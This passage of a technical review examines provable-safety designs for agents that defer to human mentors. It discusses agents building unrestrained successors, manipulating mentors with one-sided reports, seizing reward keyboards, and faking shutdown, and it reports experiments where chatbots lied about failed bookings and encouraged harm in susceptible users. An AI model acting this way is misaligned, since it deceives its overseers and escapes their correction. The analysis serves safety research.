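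This gap widens as agents become more capable. The effects of a weak agent's actions are mostly visible immediately or not at all. An agent that can plan over years and work through many other people can cause far more harm that occurs long after the action that made it inevitable.

### Harm that is hard to describe

The longer the shortest test for a harm is, the more caution the theorems require. An L large enough to cover one catastrophe with a 40-bit test also covers every other event with a test that short. There could be as many as 2^40 such tests, or about a trillion, and each further bit can double the number. Some of the events are catastrophes, but others might be the first cure for a disease or the first use of a better engineering method.

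An agent can defer for trivial reasons. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem implies that, if L is large enough, their agent yields to a mentor whenever the length of its history is a number with a short enough description, such as 2^20, even if nothing else about the situation is unusual.

The length of a test depends on the programming language behind the agent's prior. A designer could choose a language in which "power grid" is a single short word, and catastrophes involving power grids would then need a smaller L. But the same choice shortens the tests for harmless novelties involving power grids, so the agent would avoid more of those too. Changing the language helps only if it shortens the tests for harmful events relative to those for useful ones, and a designer who knew how to do that would already have part of a definition of harm.

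The test for any particular harm stays the same length as an agent grows more capable. But a more capable agent can cause more kinds of harm, including some that no weaker agent could cause and that people have never had to define. Blocking novelty also becomes a greater drawback, because the main reason to use an agent that plans better than its mentor is that it will think of things the mentor would not.

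### Harm that has happened before

Both theorems protect most strongly against the first occurrence of an event. In the 2020 design, if the mentor causes E and the next reward is positive, the agent rules out the ruinous copy for E and no longer has that reason to avoid E.

However, "E for the second time" is a separate event with its own ruinous copy, and so is "E for the third time", and so on. These copies are distinct world-models whose prior probabilities sum to at most 1, so for any fixed β only finitely many can have enough weight. Once E has happened enough times, further repetitions are no longer protected.

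Ebtekar and Cohen calculate how quickly this happens in their design. The agent's own optimising policy can be responsible for the n-th occurrence of E only if

n log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C),

where the logarithm is binary. If L is exactly the minimum that their theorem requires, the right-hand side is 1, and the agent may cause E from the second occurrence on. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the left-hand side is about 977 at n = 36 and 1,019 at n = 37, so mentors must have been responsible for the first 36 occurrences before the agent can cause one. With L a million times the minimum, the agent has to wait until about the 6,280th.

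How quickly these occurrences accumulate depends on how E is defined. If E is "the agent sends a command that shuts down the grid", it occurs once per command, but if E is "the grid is down", it occurs again at every step of the same blackout. Under the second definition, a single mentor-caused blackout that lasts 36 steps uses up the whole allowance in the example with 1,000.

The theorems still protect against a narrow event when only a broader one has a precedent. If the mentor has shut down the grid for maintenance but never during a heatwave, "shutting down the grid during a heatwave" remains unprecedented. But the test for the narrower event is longer, and if the extra condition takes 10 bits, L must be about a thousand times larger to give the same protection.

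This gap depends mainly on what the mentors do and how long the system runs, not on how clever the agent is. A careful mentor can still set a harmful precedent, because the agent may repeat the mentor's action in a context where it is dangerous. More mentor-led exploration also creates more precedents.

### Building an unrestrained successor

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent might create a successor without the Golden Handcuffs, and that a mentor who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. They leave this problem to future work. The definition of an event makes the problem especially serious, because a successor's actions don't count as the agent's actions and reach the original agent only as observations. The theorems can therefore protect against a rogue successor only by preventing the agent from creating it.

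They would do so if creating a successor were an unprecedented event with a short test. The simplest candidate is "the agent launches a program", which a test can recognise from the command alone. But many mentors would write and launch software in their ordinary work. In the example with 1,000, the guarantee for this event no longer holds once mentors have launched 36 programs, which a programmer might do in a morning.

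"The agent launches a program that will escape human control" is much closer to what the designers care about, and mentors could plausibly avoid ever doing it. But both theorems require a program that can decide whether the event has happened. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The proof relies on the halting problem: no program can decide in general whether another program will ever finish. Roughly, one can take any program and build an agent that behaves well while running it and misbehaves if it finishes, so a perfect test for misbehaviour would also decide whether the program finishes.

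Nayebi also shows that the question becomes decidable over a finite horizon, and that a randomised procedure can answer it in a reasonable time. That would make "launches a program that breaks its restraint within a million steps" a legitimate event. But this event is a forecast with a cut-off, so a successor that first breaks its restraint after the millionth step passes the test.

A more promising approach is to use a broader event that is easy to check. The designers could define a restricted program format whose programs they can verify as harmless, and apply the theorem to the event "the agent launches a program outside the approved format". The test for this event might be fairly short, and the event would include the launch of every unsafe successor if the verification were sound. The mentors would also have to avoid ever launching a program outside the format, because each such launch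 would be a precedent. The agent would be unable to launch many useful programs, which seems tolerable in a closed industrial system but a serious limitation for an agent whose job is software development.

Work on corrigibility does not supply the missing test. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) modifies an agent's goal so that the agent has no incentive to resist updates. It calls a goal recursively corrigible if any new agents the goal gives the agent a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. But this definition assumes that we already know which actions create unsafe agents, and identifying those actions is most of the problem for an agent that defers to a mentor.

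An agent might also choose to pass its restraint on to its successors. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that, under certain conditions, successors inherit an agent's shutdown behaviour because the agent has an incentive to protect the reward function that encodes it. This argument does not carry over well to the Golden Handcuffs agent, whose optimising policy plans as if it will never yield to a mentor. The rule that makes the agent yield lies outside that policy. The policy might give a successor its aversion to large losses, but it has no comparable reason to include the rule.

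This gap widens sharply as agents grow more capable. A weak agent cannot build a competent successor, whatever its incentives, but a capable one might write a planner in fragments over thousands of steps, none of which resembles a launch, or publish code that someone else later chooses to run. In the second case, the launch is someone else's action, so any test that catches it has to forecast what other people will do.

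## Influencing or manipulating the mentor

An agent that can predict what other people will do with its code can also predict what its mentor will do with its reports. Both safety theorems would still hold if the agent steered the mentor into causing a disaster.

The argument for this has three premises. First, the mentor's choice depends on everything that has happened so far. Cohen and Hutter define the mentor's policy, like any other, as a function of this history, and the mentors in Ebtekar and Cohen's algorithm also act on the full history. Second, the agent's own actions shape much of that history, because both agents ask the mentor less and less often and eventually pick nearly all the actions themselves. Third, both theorems exempt whatever the mentor does, even if the agent's earlier actions led the mentor to do it.

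Suppose an agent runs the control room of a power grid and sometimes asks a human operator whether to cut off a region. If the operator saw the complete alarm log, they would cut off the region in one case out of 10,000. But for six months the agent has sent summaries that list every overload but no recoveries, and the operator would now cut off the region in nine cases out of ten. If the operator then blacks out a region that was in no danger, the agent did not cause the harm in the theorems' sense.

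Steering can also loosen the limits on the agent's own actions. A corollary of Theorem 11 covers actions that the mentor would never take given the history so far. If the agent's reports produce a history after which the operator might cut off the region, the corollary no longer covers that action. A blackout that the agent steered the operator into also sets a precedent, which weakens the agent's reason to avoid causing the next one.

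The agent steers the mentor through its own actions, so the theorems could in principle prevent this. As with unsafe successors, it is hard to find a suitable event. "The agent sends the mentor a report" has a short test, but it probably has a precedent from the first day. "The agent sends a report that makes the mentor choose something they would have rejected after reading the full log" is much closer to the concern, but its test has to contain a model of the mentor. Even if 1,000 bits were enough to describe how a person responds to reports, which seems far too few, Ebtekar and Cohen's design would need an L of at least 2^1000.

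### Where informing ends and manipulating begins

An agent can influence its mentor without manipulating them. If it lists alarms in order of time, it draws the operator's attention to the latest one, even if it didn't take into account what the operator would notice. Here the influence is a side effect. Influence is a means to reward when the agent picks an ordering *because* its world-models predict that the operator's response will raise its reward. That can be harmless, or even the agent's job, as when it warns of a fire so that the operator will clear the building. Manipulation also requires that the message work by getting around the mentor's judgement. A rough sign of this is that the message would lose its effect if the mentor understood why the agent had chosen it. The one-sided summaries would lose their effect, whereas a fire warning would still work.

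Checking whether an agent's statements are false is a poor test of manipulation. Every line in the summaries given to the operator was true, but the summaries misled by omission. Conversely, a simplified diagram can get details wrong and still leave the operator better informed.

A more principled test compares the mentor's conclusion with the one they would reach after ideal deliberation, with enough time and all the relevant facts. On this view, a message is manipulative to the extent that the agent chose it to move the mentor away from that ideal conclusion. But nobody has a precise definition of ideal deliberation, and the theorems need an exact test, even though engineers can use a vague one when they write guidelines for staff. People also work out hard questions by talking to each other, so the conclusion a mentor would reach alone may be the wrong benchmark.

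The difference between a side effect and a means to reward is easier to define precisely. One can remove the mentor's response from the agent's calculation and check whether the agent would still send the same message. The 2020 and 2026 designs both, in effect, already remove part of that response.

### Whether these agents have a motive

When Cohen and Hutter's agent calculates the value of a policy, it assumes that it will follow that policy forever, although the mentor will sometimes choose the action. The Golden Handcuffs agent likewise optimises as if it would never defer. So neither agent counts improving the answers it will get when it defers as a benefit.

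Suppose a slanted report reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 now. The agent has a 10% chance of deferring at the next step, and if it does, the report would lead the mentor to choose an action worth 0.9 instead of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, an agent that planned for its own deferrals would value the slant at 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.027, more than the 0.01 it would lose. An agent that plans as if it will never defer counts only the 0.01 loss, so it sends the honest report.

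This removes one motive to manipulate, but doesn't give the agent a motive to keep the mentor well informed. The agent is indifferent to what the mentor will choose, so it may mislead them whenever doing so carries a slightly smaller penalty. If the honest report were the one with the 0.01 penalty, the same agent would send the slanted one.

The mentor who answers the agent's queries may also approve budgets, repair equipment and decide which tasks the agent gets. The agent's world-models predict these actions too, so the agent has reasons to influence the mentor that are unrelated to deferral. If it plants a belief in the mentor to win a larger budget, the mentor will still hold that belief when the agent next defers.

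Ebtekar and Cohen discuss a related problem with shutdown buttons. A designer might build an agent that plans as if the button will never be pressed, so it has no reason to protect the button. But the agent may learn that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap an agent that kept moving after a press. It may then play dead whenever someone presses the button. Playing dead would reduce its reward, so it may try to persuade people or acquire power to remove the vulnerability. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own design to be more robust because its trigger is internal, and a mentor can take over and redirect the agent if something unexpected goes wrong. They have not proved this, and it depends on the mentor's judgement still being sound at that point.

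The protection could also disappear in a practical version of either design. Engineers would probably approximate these agents with neural networks trained on real episodes, which include steps where the mentor acted. If slanted reports tend to precede mentor actions that earn high rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning will make slanted reports more common. To prevent this, the engineers would have to exclude the rewards from the mentor's actions from the training signal.

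### When the mentor also supplies the reward

In many proposals, the person who answers the agent's queries also scores its work. This gives the agent a direct motive to influence that person, because it considers the scores when planning, even if it doesn't consider the answers.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a version of this problem in which an operator in Oxford evaluates the agent by typing a number at a keyboard. Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, the reward is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard, and in the other it is how satisfied the operators are with the agent's behaviour. Under the first model, the best plan is to take over the keyboard, which researchers call wireheading. Cohen and Hutter warn that doing this stably could require control over all existing infrastructure.

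They argue that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying it to find out which model is right, whereas a sufficiently pessimistic agent would not. Suppose the agent gives the keyboard model a 60% probability and the satisfaction model 40%, and honest work earns 0.7 per step under both. Taking over the keyboard earns 1 per step if the keyboard model is right. If the satisfaction model is right, it earns 0 for one step, after which the operators let the agent go back to work. With γ = 0.9, the attempt is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0.63 under the satisfaction model. The average is about 0.85, so the Bayesian agent makes the attempt, and it would do so even if it gave the keyboard model only a 20% chance. An agent with β at 0.6 or above keeps both models and judges the attempt by its worst case, 0.63, so it continues working for 0.7.

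Cohen and Hutter describe the arguments for worry and for reassurance as equally informal, and do not claim to have settled the matter. They say a pessimist should take the worry more seriously and demand a more rigorous argument for reassurance.

There are at least two reasons to share their caution. The first is that the agent must keep the satisfaction model in its set. As long as nobody tampers with the keyboard, no evidence can separate the two models, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. If the keyboard model is 10 bits shorter, it is about a thousand times more probable. If these were the only two models, the agent would leave the satisfaction model out of its set at any β below about 0.999.

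The second reason is more serious here because manipulation earns reward under the satisfaction model. If the agent can earn 0.95 by misleading the operators into being pleased, it earns 0.95 under both models, so pessimism about which model is right won't make it prefer honest work that earns 0.7. The agent would also need to keep a third model under consideration, in which the reward depends on what the operators would think if they knew everything the agent had done. This model also fits the past perfectly if the agent has never deceived anyone, but it is more complicated and probably starts with a lower prior. The argument might therefore stop the agent from tampering with the keyboard without stopping it from manipulating the person who uses it.

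### Treating a manipulated mentor as a trap

Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a post that predates her 2019 paper, includes manipulation in its theory. The agent in this version starts without knowing the environment or the reward function, and learns about both from an advisor who knows them. In some states, which the post calls corrupt, the advisor's actions are no longer a reliable source of information. The post's examples of corruption are sabotage of the channel between advisor and agent, manipulation of the advisor, and replacement of the advisor by someone else. The reward signal may become unreliable in the same way.

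The solution is to treat corruption as a trap. In every hypothesis about which states are corrupt, the designer replaces those states with a single state that gives zero reward and has no exit, and then runs the usual algorithm. If the hypotheses differ on whether an action leads to corruption, the agent could lose a great deal by guessing, so it asks its advisor. An uncorrupted advisor picks an action that avoids corruption, and the agent learns from the choice. According to *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's later paper, this approach ensures under certain assumptions that nothing ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice, and in particular that the agent's own advisor cannot lead it into a corrupt state.

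The result in the post depends mostly on those assumptions. It must be possible to avoid corruption for a long time without giving up much value, and the advisor must behave as if the agent would follow the worst possible policy from the moment corruption occurs. Kosoy calls this second assumption much too strong in general, because by then the agent may have learned enough to notice the corruption and carry on alone. The advisor may sometimes choose a worse action, but a parameter that measures how reliably it picks better ones has to grow faster than the two-thirds power of the agent's planning horizon. An agent that plans a thousand times further ahead therefore needs an advisor more than a hundred times as reliable by this measure.

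A comment on the post identifies a gap in the definition of avoidable corruption. Being hit in the face with a brick before the third round counts as avoidable even if the agent is certain to be hit, as long as it could have dodged and suffers no lasting loss. The condition therefore rules out only corruption that does lasting damage, and may allow a brief deception that changes one answer.

Dividing states into corrupt and uncorrupt is also unrealistic. Suppose each daily report makes the mentor's judgement 0.1% less reliable than the day before. No single report clearly corrupts the mentor, but after 1,000 days their judgement is only about 37% as reliable as it was originally. A theory that allowed for gradual corruption would need to limit the total amount, and the advisor would have to keep each increment small without noticing any of them.

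The central assumption, that the advisor avoids corrupting actions, becomes harder to satisfy as the agent grows more capable, because the advisor has to know which actions are corrupting. Reading a weak agent's reports is safe, but if an agent can predict how the advisor will react to each sentence, opening its report may itself lead to corruption, and the advisor can't check this beforehand.

### Rewards the agent cannot steer

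Another approach is to remove the agent's motive for manipulating the mentor instead of the opportunity. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that are still learning what to maximise while they maximise it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker would give the child a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor would give a reward of 1 if medicine is.

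If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's own policy changes which reward function it should expect to learn. Rigging can be wasteful as well as dishonest. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whatever the right career is, the child still asks her, because it expects a total of 9 that way and only 1 from asking the father. The child accepts a loss under both reward functions in order to choose between them.

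A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the expected reward function. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent. The child then has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the choice of parent doesn't change the expected reward function.

This condition does not rule out all manipulation. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

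The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. Facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the complete history, and μ ranges over the possible environments. The history affects the agent's beliefs about R only by changing its beliefs about which environment it is in. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because either answer then reveals the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward functions by using a large enough set of environments.

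An experiment tested these ideas with the same two parents on a grid of four squares by three, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent knew it. The ordinary agent avoided asking either parent, because it could count half the banker's reward as long as it hadn't asked. It calculated its score as 4.9, but its score under the correct reward function was −0.1. In another version, the parents' answers were independent, and the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a score of 5.2, but its score under the correct reward function was 2.45.

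Armstrong and colleagues repaired both agents by making the reward depend on what the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy of walking straight to her. The repaired agents earned 0.9 and 5.0. The repair is like telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

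This repair could remove the motive to manipulate a mentor who also scores the agent's work, but it cannot repair the deferral itself, because a mentor who takes over has to deal with the situation the agent has created. If the agent has started a fire, knowing what the mentor would have done had the agent never been switched on is little help. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", even though people want a mentor largely because they cannot settle everything in advance.

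### Recognising a manipulative message

If the motive remains, the mentor needs a way to notice manipulation. One optimistic argument is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. A manipulator might generate many messages and send the one it predicts will affect the mentor most. A program equally good at predicting people could foresee that effect and either warn the mentor or withhold the message. It could also explain the error in a false claim, or help the mentor stick to a policy of not giving in to threats.

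In a more formal version, the defending program knows everything the manipulator knows, and treats the mentor's stated view only as evidence of what the mentor would conclude after ideal deliberation. No message can then shift the program's estimate in a direction the manipulator could predict, because the program has already accounted for that shift. This works for an assistant that weighs people's judgements, but not for the agents in this literature, which carry out whatever action the mentor chooses.

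The manipulator also has an advantage because it sees every message it considered, while the defender sees only the one it sent. Suppose the agent writes ten natural drafts of each report and always sends the most persuasive. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the chosen draft is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. An honest report would be at least that persuasive about 6% of the time, so one such report isn't enough to show manipulation. After 20 reports the pattern would be unmistakable if the defender knew how persuasive honest reports normally are, but by then the mentor might already have made an irreversible choice.

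Even then, the defender can only tell that the messages all support the same conclusion. An honest adviser's messages would too, if the evidence did. To tell the two apart, the defender must judge whether the conclusion is right, which is hardest on moral and philosophical questions, where people disagree about what counts as good reasoning. A filter that flags unexpected changes of mind would also flag genuine ones. If people came to rely on such filters, the spread of new ideas would start to depend on whether the filters predicted them.

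The most important objection here, though, is that the argument assumes the agent and its mentor are equally skilled. An agent that defers to a mentor becomes dangerous in this way when it predicts people better than the mentor does. The mentor would then need help from a second program of comparable ability, and someone would have to show that this program could be trusted.

Another defence is to restrict what the agent may say. The mentor keeps a diary and writes down the reasons for any complicated plan before acting on it. The agent must do the same, using only explanations that the mentor could have written. This would exclude arguments designed to exploit quirks that no human author would think of, but the agent could still write down every good argument for its plan and none against it.

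### What experiments show

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a motive to please people leads to manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round of further training, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models and learned from their approval and disapproval. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

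Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who would approve of such encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot learned to identify these users from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

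The obvious remedies did not work well. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples until they made up 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. They also used a second language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. But it learned to talk users out of booking with questions that a mentor would find much harder to object to than a lie, such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

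Reading the chatbot's written reasoning would not have revealed the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer.

The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call its advice task unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small by 2026 standards. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show any increase in harm. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study of real people by Wen and colleagues, which found similar but milder effects.

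None of the chatbots could defer, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about whether agents would steer a mentor's choices. The chatbots also found their tactics by trying things at random, which pessimistic agents are designed not to do. The experiment is more relevant to a mentor who also supplies the reward. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are somewhat protected because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it. A mentor lacks this protection because the agent has a long record of how that person responds.

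It is uncertain how much knowing its mentor well would help an agent influence them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results on personalised messages. A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation and attributed persuasion mainly to the amount of factual content.

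*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026), a more recent paper by the same group, compares AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win a £1,000 bonus.

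This shows that AI systems can persuade people, which is only part of the argument about mentors. The systems tried to persuade because the experiment required it, so the results are not evidence that a deferring agent would want to. Changing someone's opinion in a text conversation is also easier than getting a trained operator to black out a region, especially an operator who knows that the agent may be misleading them.

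Hackenburg and colleagues also found evidence that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. This suggests that mentor designs could take a simple precaution by having the agent send queries in a short, fixed format and letting the mentor take as long as they like to answer. Even then, the mentor would face an agent about as persuasive as a coached expert limited to a few lines.

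## Mentors who make mistakes or contradict themselves

Mentors also go wrong without any influence from the agent, in at least four ways. The operator in the grid control room may occasionally press the wrong button, which is a random slip. An operator who always overestimates how much load a cable can carry has a systematic bias. One who applies stricter rules in the morning than at night is inconsistent over time. Two operators who share the job may disagree with each other, even if each is consistent over time.

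### Learning an erratic mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn to model a very erratic mentor. Each mentor-model is a policy, so it can be random and can depend on the history in any way. A policy can describe an operator who follows the manual 99% of the time and otherwise presses a button at random, or one who is careful for the first fifty alarms of the day and careless afterwards. Inconsistency with a cause the agent can't see, such as a bad night's sleep, looks random to the agent. A policy can describe that too, although the right probabilities may be very hard to calculate.

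In the 2020 paper, the history contains actions, observations and rewards, but no record of who chose each action. The behaviour of a mentor who tires after many queries therefore counts as a policy only if the agent's observations also show when the mentor acted. Designers could easily add this information to the observations if they realised it was needed.

The safety theorem doesn't use the mentor-models, so an erratic mentor doesn't change the limits on the agent's own actions. But the mentor's errors do lower the standard the agent must match. If an operator earns 0.9 on careful steps and 0.2 on the one step in ten when they are careless, the agent is guaranteed to match only their average of 0.83.

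A mentor's consistent bias can hurt an agent's performance more than randomness does. In the earlier coin example, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, a mentor who flips a fair coin shows the agent the reward for both choices. A mentor who always picks tails never shows it the reward for heads, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps a world-model in which heads is disastrous, and it picks tails forever. It matches its mentor, as the theorem requires, but gets half the reward it could have.

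The agent is also slow to adjust to a new mentor, because it learns about the mentor only from steps where the mentor acts, and these become rare. If the agent is asking on one step in 1,000 when a new mentor takes over, it needs about 10,000 steps to see ten of the new mentor's choices. Until then, it decides when to ask based largely on the previous mentor's record.

### How slips add up

Neither safety theorem limits what the mentor does. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a catastrophic mistake at each deferral, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of getting through n deferrals without one is (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which is about 90% for 1,000 deferrals, 37% for 10,000, and 0.005% for 100,000. For a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 deferrals, the mentor must make a catastrophic mistake no more than about once in a million deferrals.

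With γ = 0.9, the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's design gives mentors more than 100,000 of the first million steps, even if the agent never sees any danger. The schedule also never ends, so a mentor with any constant chance of a catastrophic slip eventually makes one with probability 1. In the 2020 design, the query probability goes to zero, but that doesn't bound the total number of queries either. The same accumulation of risk makes trial and error fatal for an agent that explores by itself.

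A mentor's record in ordinary work will usually understate the risk of deferring to them, because the agent asks more often when a situation is new or looks dangerous. Suppose an operator makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 routine decisions but once in 100 emergencies. If 2% of deferrals are emergencies and the rest are routine, the operator will make a catastrophic error about once in 4,800 deferrals, or about 21 times the routine rate.

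A second opinion is less useful when both people share the same bias. If two operators each make independent mistakes on one question in 10,000, both will be wrong on the same question only once in 100 million. But if both learned a cable's capacity from the same faulty manual, the second will confirm the first one's mistake.

### Actions the mentor takes only rarely

The corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" is about actions the mentor would never take. Cohen and Hutter define these as actions that have exactly zero probability under the mentor's policy.

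The weakness of this result is the phrase "exactly zero". Suppose the mentor is a factory operator who should check that nobody is standing nearby before restarting a machine. The operator is sometimes in a hurry and skips the check once in 1,000 restarts. Skipping saves time, and the reward counts only time. Because the operator sometimes skips the check, the corollary doesn't exclude skipping it. An agent that has learned that skipping increases its reward may therefore do it at every restart.

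Over 10,000 restarts, the operator would skip about 10 checks and the agent would skip all 10,000. If each skipped check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, the chance of an injury is 0.1% with the operator and 63% with the agent, even though the agent does only things the operator sometimes does.

For a human mentor, the corollary may rule out no actions, because a tired operator could press any button on the panel. If every button has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being pressed, no action has a probability of zero.

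Designers might instead consider the event that someone takes an action that the mentor had less than a 1% chance of taking. But the mentor will sometimes cause this event. A mentor who makes one particular mistake once in 1,000 deferrals sets the first precedent after 1,000 deferrals on average. In the 2026 design, with L a thousand times the minimum, the agent may cause the event itself after 36 precedents, which would take about 36,000 deferrals. Any other rare mistake by the mentor also counts towards the 36.

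An event can also be a pattern of actions, such as skipping the check ten times in a row. This pattern has a short test, and an operator who skips one check in 1,000 at random would practically never produce it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would therefore probably not be the first to do so. However, it could skip nine checks, carry out the tenth, and start again.

### Why pessimism does not preserve the mentor's frequencies

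Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Their coin example (Theorem 15) rules this out, because the agent favours heads at every level of pessimism.

The proof relies on the agent eventually having to match its mentor. A fair coin has a value of 0.75. Suppose the agent has just chosen tails, and heads never gets ahead in the steps that follow. Its best option would then be to alternate between tails and heads, for a value of 1/2 + γ/(2(1 + γ)). With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.737, below the coin's 0.75. Heads must therefore get ahead within some fixed number of steps, and the same argument applies at the next tails. For γ = 0.9 the limit is 48 steps, and the long-run share of heads must be at least about 51%. An agent that knows the reward for each side could choose heads every time.

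Cohen and Hutter also imagine an observer who watches the choices and compares two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it is slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the coin was biased, but when the agent is in charge, this happens with probability 1.

This result can hold alongside the safety theorem because the theorem only concerns who takes the last step toward an event. Here the event is "the observer becomes 99% sure", which has an easy test and which the mentor alone would probably never cause. When one more heads would complete it, the ruinous copy predicts zero reward for choosing heads, so a pessimistic agent avoids heads. But the agent sometimes defers, and the mentor's coin then lands heads half the time. At a high enough β, this result and the theorem can both hold only if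 the mentor probably completes the event, after a long run of choices by the agent has made that possible. The event then has a precedent, and the agent can choose heads freely.

In the coin example this is good, because heads is better. But the theorem would also hold if heads meant skipping a safety check and the reward didn't count injuries. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to exaggerate every rare habit. If the mentor picked heads only once in 1,000 steps, the agent would need a value of just 0.5005 to match it. Whether the agent went further would depend on how much its remaining world-models disagreed about heads.

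The level of pessimism thus controls how the agent treats novelty, but not how closely it follows its mentor's habits. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a different approach, proposed in 2025 by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in which the agent maximises reward while staying close to a demonstrated human policy. This constraint can stop the agent from often taking actions that are rare in the human policy, and it would also stop the agent from always choosing heads.

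### Several mentors who disagree

The 2020 agent can have only one mentor. If two operators share the role and a coin toss decides who answers, the agent treats them as a single random mentor. Suppose one operator earns 0.9 during storms and 0.5 in calm weather, the other earns 0.5 during storms and 0.9 in calm weather, and each kind of weather lasts a long time. The agent then only has to match their average, 0.7. The standard could be even lower if the operators had incompatible plans, because a policy that keeps switching between two good plans may complete neither.

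The Golden Handcuffs agent does much better here. Its standard is the mentor who would do best from the current situation, which in this example means 0.9 in any weather. Its rollouts also give one mentor's plan time to work.

However, extra mentors slow the agent's learning. One term in Ebtekar and Cohen's performance bound grows with 1/ε², where ε is the smallest probability with which the agent picks any mentor that counts towards the standard. With k equally likely mentors, 1/ε² equals k², so that term is a hundred times larger with ten mentors than with one.

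Safety gets worse with each added mentor, because Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee lasts only until one of the mentors causes the event. If four operators would never skip the safety check and a fifth sometimes does, the guarantee against skipping it ends the first time the fifth does. Ebtekar and Cohen also give a version of the "wouldn't do" corollary that excludes only actions every mentor would avoid. That version assumes short programs can describe the mentors, which is unlikely for people.

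The rate at which the mentors themselves cause catastrophes is the average of their individual rates, if all are equally likely to act. With four mentors who each cause a catastrophe once in a million steps and a fifth who does so once in 1,000, the average is about once in 5,000 steps, which is about 200 times the rate of the careful mentors.

When the agent defers because it predicts a large loss, the algorithm lets any mentor take over, so designers could reserve those steps for the most careful one. The scheduled rollouts are harder to restrict, because the agent can learn from a mentor only by sometimes picking them. A careless mentor who gets one rollout in 1,000 would still act on more than 100 of the first million steps.

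Mentors who are each safe can also cause a disaster together. Suppose one operator always disconnects the backup supply before maintenance and leaves the main supply on, while another shuts down the main supply and leaves the backup on. If the first operator's rollout ends halfway and the second takes over without checking the backup, the region loses power. Ebtekar and Cohen call for research into how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe when they inherit the results of other policies' actions.

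### A merely sane advisor

Kosoy studies how many errors an advisor can make before the guarantees fail. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* required an advisor whose most likely action was the optimal one. The sequel, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, requires only that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes choose a good one, as in the 2019 paper. Here, a good action means a nearly optimal one. In exchange for this weaker requirement, the agent must be able to observe the reward directly.

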